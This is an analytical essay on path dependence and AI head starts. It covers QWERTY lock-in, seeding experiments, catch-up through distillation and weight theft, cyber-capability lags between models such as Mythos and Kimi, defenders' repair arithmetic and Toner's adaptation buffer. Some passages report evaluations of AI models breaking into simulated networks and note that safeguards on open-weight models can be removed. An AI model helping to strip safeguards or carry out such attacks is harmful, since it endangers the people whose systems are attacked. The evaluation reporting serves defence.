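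The economic historian Paul David thought the decisive event was the arrival of touch typing late in that decade, because its inventors adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Offices bought machines that typists could use, so new typists learned the keyboard that offices already had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but learning a new one was expensive for typists, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY. By then engineers had found ways to prevent jamming with any arrangement of letters.

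David wrote that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". He pointed to a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to US Navy experiments during the Second World War, retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis searched for those experiments. They eventually found the Navy's report in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, the headquarters of an organisation promoting Dvorak's keyboard. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) reported virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and they retold the search in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996).

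In the Navy's trial, 14 typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard and went from 32 words a minute to 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which left out much of the early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that using the average of the first four tests instead of the first test was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also found a report that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment.

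A more careful trial in the 1950s, for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the American government, had the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

Liebowitz and Margolis clearly won the argument about retraining. Their case against David's account of how QWERTY came to dominate is weaker. They showed that fast typists used other machines too, such as Thomas Osborne, who typed 142 words a minute on a Caligraph in 1889. But Puffert points out that they never answered David's claim about typing schools. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists, without showing that any did so when QWERTY was taking over. Puffert also cites an estimate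 by the design researcher Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, while the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put the gap at 2% to 6% at most.

The economist Neil Kay disputed a different part of the story, the idea that the layout was an accident. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, he counted how often neighbouring typebars on an 1896 Remington would have struck one after the other if someone had typed *A Tale of Two Cities* on it. This would have happened 158 times with QWERTY, or about once every 860 words, compared with 5,099 times with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 times with an alphabetical one. Kay concluded that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit.

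Kay's count is persuasive for the 1870s, but the layout's advantage was that it prevented jams, and typists kept it long after their machines had stopped jamming. Arthur thought this was the most common kind of lock-in. People adopt something for sound reasons, conditions change, and by then their skills and equipment depend on it. The history of QWERTY is decent evidence that the effects of early conditions can last, but it does little to show that they leave people much worse off.

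### When somebody can profit from a better start

Liebowitz and Margolis's more general objection to Arthur was that people can foresee a bad outcome and make money by preventing it. In one of Arthur's examples, everybody has the same taste. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter. Technology B is worth only 4 at first, but gains 0.3 with every adopter. Each buyer in turn chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 if those 90 buyers had chosen it instead.

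The owner of B could avoid this by selling below cost. The first buyer needs 6 in compensation, the second 5.7, the third 5.4, and so on down to nothing after twenty buyers, for a total of 63. After that, buyers choose B without compensation, and the owner can recover the money by raising the price. On this view, the market corrects many of the early accidents that matter, and an outsider who tries to choose the first users is doing what someone else already has an incentive to do.

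That works if B has an owner who knows in advance how good it will become. Puffert replies that in most of the disputed cases nobody knew. Stephenson could not have foreseen the locomotives of 1900. B may also have no owner. British railways kept hauling coal in tiny wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although one historian estimated that bigger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most wagons were replaced. The change came only after the government nationalised both industries.

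A foundation or government has the most reason to choose a technology's first users when no company would profit from choosing them well, as with free software. A company selling a chatbot, by contrast, will spend its own money to find good early customers.

Sponsors can also overcome a rival's earlier start. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale before JVC's VHS but lost to it. JVC shared its system with several large competitors, who quickly built factories, and its cassettes could hold a full American football game. The Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur* illustrates increasing returns with Facebook against Myspace and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista. Myspace, Yahoo and AltaVista had all started earlier than the companies that beat them.

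### Experiments on choosing the first users

Historians can observe each case only once, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts created sixteen versions of an online music market for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands, and 14,341 people used it to listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the others to separate "worlds", eight in each of two experiments, and showed them how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

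The worlds started out identical but produced different hits. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th out of 48 among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. When visitors could see the download counts, popular songs were also more popular, and success was harder to predict. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

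In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts deliberately turned the chart upside down, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded less overall. These results roughly match the arithmetic of the hospital example. A false early lead can make a product succeed if people like it about as well as its rivals, but it is much less likely to overcome a strong preference.

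Lori Beaman and colleagues tested ways of choosing first users among farmers in Malawi, for whom mistakes are expensive. Their paper, *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), describes a trial in 200 villages that promoted pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold rainwater. Two farmers in each village received training and were supposed to teach the rest. In some villages the government's agricultural adviser chose the two, as usual. In others the researchers mapped who talked to whom and used a computer model to pick the pair. One version of the model assumed that a farmer would adopt the technique after hearing about it from one person, and another assumed that it took two. A cheaper method used the distance between homes instead of the map.

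In nearly half of the villages where the adviser chose which farmers to train, nobody else had taken up pit planting after three years. The technique spread further where the researchers chose them on the assumption that farmers needed to hear about it from two people. This is probably because two trained farmers at opposite ends of a village may each have ten friends and convince none of them, since each friend hears about it only once. If the two share five friends, those five hear about it from both.

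Mapping a village's social network is expensive, and Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi doubt that it is usually worth it. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, they proved for several standard models of diffusion that slightly more first users, chosen at random, can spread information further than the best possible smaller group. Simulations on real social networks gave similar results. Suppose that 40% of the people in a town belong to one well-connected group, and that news reaching any of them reaches them all. One person chosen at random is outside the group 60% of the time, but five people chosen at random are all outside it only about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power). Finding the town's best-connected resident would therefore do only slightly better than choosing five people at random.

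These results are compatible because Akbarpour and colleagues mostly studied news that people pass on after hearing it from one contact. A few extra random users are enough to spread a warning about a software flaw, but not a risky new way of growing food, because random users are usually too scattered for anyone to hear from two of them. Both studies also measure only how far a fixed technology spreads, so they miss cases like the Navy's reactor, where the first user changed what everyone else received.

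### Ding on breadth of adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people who study technology and national power pay too much attention to who is first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examined general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are used across most of the economy and improve for decades. Ding argues that countries pulled ahead by spreading a new technology through more industries than other countries did, which often took several decades, rather than by inventing and dominating a new industry, as is commonly believed.

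Ding's most useful case is the period before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals, the most scientifically advanced new industry, and made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to how widely American firms adopted machine tools, which they used to make goods such as sewing machines and bicycles, and to the large number of mechanical engineers that American colleges trained. He makes a similar argument about Japan, whose firms dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding attributes this to American businesses' broader use of computers.

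If he is right, being first in one industry did little for the wider economy. A government that wants its country to gain from AI should then worry less about having the best model six months early and more about whether ordinary firms have people who can use it.

Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, and a country that adopts technology widely usually has other advantages, such as a large domestic market. His argument is about which country grows richer over decades, so it doesn't cover a weapon that needs to work only once. It also doesn't conflict with Cowan's argument, since a technology can spread widely in a form that its first user happened to need.

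### Which of these models fits AI

The best example of Arthur's mechanism in AI is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software such as calendars and databases, which Anthropic published in November 2024. A connector is more useful when it follows a popular protocol, so each adopter made the protocol more attractive to the next. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google followed in April. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software. An early design choice spread to most of the industry in a few months, but, as with VHS, this happened because competitors could use it too. Anyone who wants to influence how AI systems identify themselves or ask permission before acting has a similar opportunity while few systems do either.

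The choice of model seems much easier to reverse. Menlo Ventures, in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, estimated that OpenAI's share of businesses' use of language models fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% by the middle of 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The same survey found that only 11% of businesses had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Individual customers were fairly loyal, but OpenAI still lost its lead. One would expect this when use grows quickly and new customers care more about a model's quality than about how many others use it.

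*User data* could have stronger effects. In the American government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google's huge volume of searches helped it improve its results in ways smaller rivals couldn't match. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of that data with competitors. A chatbot company may similarly learn from its users' corrections. But much of the data that ties people to a chatbot is personal. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, which makes it inconvenient to leave. That keeps existing users but doesn't improve the product for new ones, so it produces loyalty rather than the growing lead in Arthur's model.

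Falling prices mostly support Ding's argument. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A business that waited those two years paid less than 1/200 of the original price for the same ability. It lost little by waiting, unless its competitors had used the time to build a lasting advantage.

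Countries can also already lead in developing AI without leading in its use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated that 28% of working-age people in the United States used AI tools in the second half of 2025. That put the country 24th in the world, although American companies made most of the leading models. The figure for the United Arab Emirates was 64%. These estimates count anyone who used AI at all and don't distinguish asking a chatbot for recipes from reorganising a firm's accounts department, so they can't yet show whether countries with broad adoption will gain as Ding expects.

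Competition among the leading developers also makes it unlikely that choosing who gets a model first will decide which company's model people use in five years. When OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same mathematical hypothesis within days of each other in October 2026, neither company's early customers had given it an ability that the other lacked. The choice is more likely to have a lasting effect where the first users set a standard, train other people, or make a change that remains when they switch to another model.

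## How long does a head start last, and what is it worth?

First users can make changes ahead of everybody else only during their *head start*, which begins when they get access to a capability and ends when others, including adversaries, have it too. The defenders who received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had about seven months before anybody could download a model that was roughly as good at breaking into simulated networks, though OpenAI had nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks.

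### How others catch up

A rival can develop the same capability independently, as OpenAI did when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of Anthropic doing so. It rarely starts from nothing, because researchers publish some of their methods and take others with them when they change jobs. Once others hear that something is possible, they also know it is worth trying.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text-writing model, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, but by August two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of donated computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so it is hard to tell what the delay achieved.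 Copying GPT-2 was fairly easy because OpenAI had described its design in detail. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI published almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023.

Training also gets cheaper, so followers with less money can eventually afford what only the leader could before. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

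Followers can save more effort through *distillation*, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model on its answers. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that followers can also have the stronger model grade their own model's work. Anthropic says it has traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of distilling from Anthropic. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. It requires access to the stronger model, so a developer can make it harder by restricting the model to a few partners rather than selling it to everybody.

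An adversary can avoid training its own model by stealing a developer's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and perhaps major terrorist groups to try. Theft could eliminate the developer's head start over the thief without the developer noticing, although the thief would still need powerful computers to run the model.

The last route is an *open-weight* release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model. A criminal gang can therefore wait for one capable developer to publish instead of training or stealing a model itself.

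### Cheaper computing also helps the leaders

If training costs keep falling, one might expect the leaders' advantage to disappear. Pilz, Heim and Brown, who worked at Georgetown University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, explain why it may not. In their model, money buys calculations and calculations produce performance. If *i* is the money spent on training, *f*h is the number of calculations that hardware delivers for that money, and *f*a is the performance that the algorithms get out of those calculations, then

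performance = *f*a(*f*h(*i*)).

Better chips improve *f*h and better methods improve *f*a. Each improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, which helps the leader as well as everyone behind.

By the paper's figures, AI chips doubled their value for money about every two years, and better algorithms halved the calculations needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these would halve the cost of training about every six and a half months. If those rates applied to a model that costs $100 million, a company with $10 million could train an equivalent after about 22 months, and a research group with $1 million could do so after a little over three and a half years. But by the time the company catches up with the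 original model, $100 million buys ten times as much effective computing as it did at the start, so a leader that has kept up its spending has a better model. Leading developers have increased their spending, which widens the gap further.

At these rates, a follower seven months behind has slightly less than half the leader's budget. This is a rough guide, because language models may improve at a different rate and the calculation ignores distillation and theft.

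But the leader's newer model isn't always useful. Pilz and colleagues describe *performance ceilings*, where further improvement hardly matters. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best one today has almost no advantage over an ordinary one. In direct contests, though, even a tiny lead can be valuable. For example, a trader who is slightly faster than everyone else can take most of the profit.

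The value of a head start in dangerous capabilities depends partly on whether a stronger model can protect people from a weaker one. In cybersecurity it often can, because the stronger model can find a flaw before the weaker one does. But in biology, Pilz and colleagues warn, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly worse model. In that case, the leader could stay ahead indefinitely and still be unable to protect people from such agents.

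### How far behind the followers are

scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lag. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to become as good as the leader is now. Most published figures are backward-looking, since calculating them doesn't require a forecast. But defenders with early access to a new model need to know the forward-looking gap, which can be much longer if the leader has just made a large advance.

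*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), compares the date each major open-weight model became available with the date of the first publicly available closed model that had the same score on a broad index. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, it was 64 days behind. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

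Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared countries over a longer period using its own index and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in particular for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks.

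| Follower | Compared on | Lag behind the best closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight) | General ability, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | General ability, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | General ability, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
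| Best Chinese models since 2023 | General ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

Most 2026 estimates put Chinese models three to seven months behind, with CAISI's estimate slightly higher. Some of the spread comes from the choice of test. For example, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on an index that emphasises everyday office and coding work, but it was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which gives more credit for difficult problems.

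The lag in hacking can also differ from the lag in general ability. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat recent American models at many kinds of work, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models turned about 20 into attacks that could run any program the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

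It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking, so 4 to 7 months was a shorter lag. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese laboratories could fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

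All of these figures are measured from when a model becomes available to outsiders. Developers have their models earlier, so their head start is longer than their customers'. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported outside tests in which a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks. This evidence alone would suggest that Anthropic's partners had a head start of only a few weeks over OpenAI's.

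Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a different result by combining about fifteen tests, most of which measure *exploitation*, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

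Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so a real difference could hardly show up. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at *finding* flaws, because the companies using it had also started spending much more on looking for them. OpenAI therefore seems to have come close within weeks, closer at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

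Being seven months ahead of trend means that, at the usual pace of progress, the best model in the world would have reached this level in about November 2026. The head start over a given rival could be shorter or longer than seven months, because a rival can beat the trend, as OpenAI partly did, and a follower that is usually behind the frontier might take longer.

In July, scaling01 extrapolated Moonshot's rate of improvement and estimated that the company would match Mythos Preview's general ability in late December. That would be about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a 90% interval of 7 to 10.6 months.

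In hacking, at least, Moonshot caught up near the early end of that range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Kimi's weights became available five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

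AISI tested only three networks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro might do worse at writing difficult attacks, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. Still, a defender who assumed in April that criminals would have a comparable model by the end of the year would have been about right.

### Benefits that outlast the lead

Whether seven months is a long time depends on what the first users do with them. Suppose a trading firm gets a model that predicts prices better than its rivals' models, and earns an extra $2 million a month. When the rivals get an equally good model after seven months, the extra income stops. The firm keeps the $14 million it gained, but it no longer has an advantage.

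A software repair keeps working after the head start ends. If a company uses a seven-month head start to fix a flaw, attackers who get the same model in the eighth month cannot use that flaw against anyone who has installed the repair. New code can introduce new flaws, though, and users who don't install the update remain vulnerable.

An attacker's gains from a short head start can also last. If a gang gets the model first and copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital can't undo the theft by buying the same model later. Such permanent damage is partly why a few months can matter in cybersecurity when they would hardly matter to a firm choosing accounting software.

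Defenders would eventually have repaired many of the flaws without early access, so the head start is worth only the break-ins it prevents in the meantime. The same applies to the repairs to hospital software that the foundation paid for.

### How much defenders can repair in seven months

Suppose a new model makes it possible to find 10,000 serious flaws. Defenders get the model first and repair 300 flaws a month, and attackers catch up after 7 months. By then the defenders have repaired 2,100 flaws, or 21%, and the attackers can look for the other 7,900.

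If defenders could repair 600 flaws a month, they would fix 4,200, or 42%, before attackers arrive. They would fix the same number at 300 a month if they had 14 months. But the faster rate would still help after attackers arrive, because defenders would need less than 10 more months to repair the remaining 5,800 flaws, compared with more than 19 at 300 a month.

Defenders rarely start on the first day. They have to sign agreements, get permission to scan old systems, and work out which of the model's reports are real. If they start after a delay, the share they repair in time is

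repairs per month × (head start − delay) ÷ number of flaws.

| Delay before repairs begin | 300 a month, 7-month head start | 600 a month, 7-month head start | 300 a month, 14-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 months | 12% | 24% | 33% |
| 6 months | 3% | 6% | 24% |

With a three-month delay, a longer head start helps more than faster repairs, because all the extra time is usable. Starting a month sooner is worth exactly as much as holding attackers off for another month, and it is probably easier to arrange, since it doesn't depend on what a company in Beijing publishes.

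The 21% also understates the benefit, because a head start shortens the exposure of the flaws that defenders fix late too. If attackers and defenders received the model on the same day, the average flaw would be open to attack for 16.7 months before its repair. With a seven-month head start and no delay, the average falls by 38%, to 10.4 months, counting the 2,100 flaws that are never exposed as zero months.

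These figures assume that all flaws are equally dangerous and that attackers get everything at once. If 600 of the flaws are in programs that hospitals and power companies depend on, defenders can repair all 600 in the first two months, and the 21% is then a poor measure of the danger.

The repair rate is probably what most needs improving. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a researcher with early access to Mythos, who said that for months or years AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with". Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that defenders made little use of AI to sort and repair flaws. They expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but thought early access for defenders could help shift the balance.

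If flaws are already being found faster than people can fix them, a model that finds twice as many mostly makes the repair queue longer. Mythos Preview may have helped more by raising fewer false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this was one of its clearer advantages over earlier models, because people spend less time checking each report and can spend more on repairs.

### Using the gap to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks governments should plan around gaps like these. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she replies to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that AI may soon help people carry out terrible attacks, but doubts that anyone can contain that ability for more than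 a couple of years.

Her argument depends on the difference between the most advanced model and a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, so a government can hope to keep track of the few companies that do it. But the cost of reaching a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few large plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

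She proposes treating the time between the first dangerous model and when equivalent models become widespread as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what is coming and can prepare. Some of the preparation would use the new models to build better defences, but much of it wouldn't need AI. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems about the attacks they are likely to face, and plan how to restore services after a successful attack. To prepare for biological attacks, they could stockpile protective equipment and require companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case for adaptation alongside limits on what AI systems can do.

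Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can make it end later by keeping new models private for a while, which she supports even though she opposes indefinite restriction. Forecasters can make it start earlier by clearly warning of a capability before it arrives. In the repair example, a good forecast would let defenders train staff and sign agreements in advance. If that removed a three-month delay, they would repair 21% of the flaws in time instead of 12%, even if attackers caught up no later.

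The main objection is that AI improves too fast for slow institutions to use a head start. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities are doubling every four months, down from eight. At that rate they more than triple in seven months, so defenders may still be fixing the flaws one model found when the next model arrives. If each new model came seven months after the last and made another 3,000 flaws findable, defenders repairing 300 a month would fix 2,100 before the next model, and the backlog would grow by 900 each time.

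When the lag shrinks, the time left after an organisation gets started shrinks by a larger proportion. The middle of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months in 2026, a drop of less than a third. For an organisation that takes three months to get started, the usable time fell by half, from 5 months to 2.5.

Toner concedes much of this. She says she doesn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. She also notes that somebody could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. She argues only that the time is better spent preparing than trying to stop the spread for good.

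That seems right for software, where organisations differ greatly in how fast they can act. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, so even a few weeks' head start is useful. A hospital may run the same software on a scanner for ten years and need the manufacturer's approval to change it. A seven-month head start will help that hospital little unless it starts replacing or isolating its old machines before anyone has built the model that can break into them.

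## Which uses should come first, and can they be brought forward?

A hospital with old machines would benefit more from a seven-month head start if somebody had already built a tool for isolating those machines safely. Whether such a tool exists in time depends on the order in which people put AI to different uses. If nobody tries to influence that order, it depends mainly on how profitable each use is, how easily people can check the results, and how much they have to change before they can start.

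### What comes first by default

Much early business use of AI was for writing software. Anthropic sampled a million exchanges between its model Claude and business customers' own programs in August 2025, and matched 44% of them to computing and mathematical work. Office administration came second, with about 10%. In its June report on Claude's users, Anthropic (2026) put computing and mathematical work at roughly 30% of use, although only 4% of American employees have such jobs.

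Profit explains part of this. In the 2025 data, computing tasks cost businesses over 50% more than sales tasks, yet businesses ran far more of them. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 10% less were used only about 3% more, so customers seem to care more about the result's value than the model's cost. Anthropic (2026) reports that the shares of two automated uses, finding sales leads and trading in financial markets, at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. But high pay in an occupation isn't enough to bring a use forward. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet a typical Claude conversation about pharmacists' work involved only about a twentieth as much text.

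Easy checking matters because developers train models by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train for:

- everyone agrees on what a good answer is;
- checking an answer takes seconds;
- a computer can check many answers at once;
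- the check closely tracks real quality;
- it is easy to rank answers from worse to better.

Many programming tasks have most of these properties, because a programmer can write tests and run them on any proposed solution. By contrast, anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it works would take years.

Checking also limits how people use a model that can already do the work. By August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The public is often less careful. Programming has made up only about 4% of ChatGPT messages, while nearly 80% have been for practical advice, information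 and writing, much of which users can't quickly check.

Many uses also have to wait for something other than a better model. Anthropic's examples are data a firm cannot get at and a regulator's approval, and a single missing requirement can prevent a use. A company's code is usually in one place where a model can read it, whereas a plan for keeping a big customer depends on what several salespeople remember. OpenAI's Codex, an agent originally designed for programmers, shows how much the workplace matters. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, while use elsewhere was lower and patchier. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) warns that all these figures come from OpenAI. OpenAI's staff are also presumably keener on AI than most people, but they used the same product as everyone else.

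Uses do spread to other kinds of work. In June 2026, developers were still the largest group using Codex, but other office workers made up about 20% of users and their number was growing more than three times as fast, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Anthropic describes a similar pattern, in which early adopters concentrate on a few valuable uses such as coding and later adopters bring a much wider range of tasks.

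Even then, people may not use AI where it would help them most. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 34% of researchers' Claude sessions, although the scientists surveyed thought having ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

### Uses that customers won't pay for

Markets sometimes bring protective uses forward on their own. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After three crashed within a year, rival makers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft, because passengers could see the danger and would not fly in unsafe planes. Refrigerator makers likewise replaced ammonia, which could poison a household, with chemicals called CFCs. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, a harm no customer would notice at home. Nielsen expects markets to do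 badly when a harm is slow, hard to measure, or spread over many people who never bought the product.

By that test, banks will pay early for AI that checks their own software. A system that spots new epidemics will probably come late, because a city benefits from its neighbour's early warning even if it pays nothing. The 2025 business data fit this fairly well. Web security accounted for 2.3% of use, about half the share of marketing and similar writing. None of the fifteen largest categories in Anthropic's sample was for forecasting, negotiation or detecting disease.

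### Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's candidates

Those three missing uses are all on a list of AI applications that Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt want people to speed up. The list is in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), their article for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. The article is about existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom's differential technological development includes speeding up protective technologies, and the proposal applies that idea to uses of AI.

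The first kind of application helps people *understand what is coming*. Forecasting tools could warn of a new danger while people can still prepare, and automated fact-checking could help them decide which warnings to believe. If two governments trust a forecasting system with a good record, they have fewer disagreements to settle before they start negotiating.

Other applications would help people *coordinate*. Suppose one AI company would accept a pause in development of up to six months, and its rival would accept any pause of at least four. Neither reveals its limit, because doing so would weaken its bargaining position. An AI system that both companies trusted could take the two figures in confidence and report only that a five-month pause would suit them both. A similar system could inspect a laboratory for treaty breaches without passing on commercial secrets that human inspectors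 might leak.

The remaining applications protect against *specific risks*. They include AI that does safety research, strengthens computer security, or screens orders for the genetic material of dangerous viruses. If AI starts improving AI before it can do much safety research, models could gain capabilities faster than people learn to control them.

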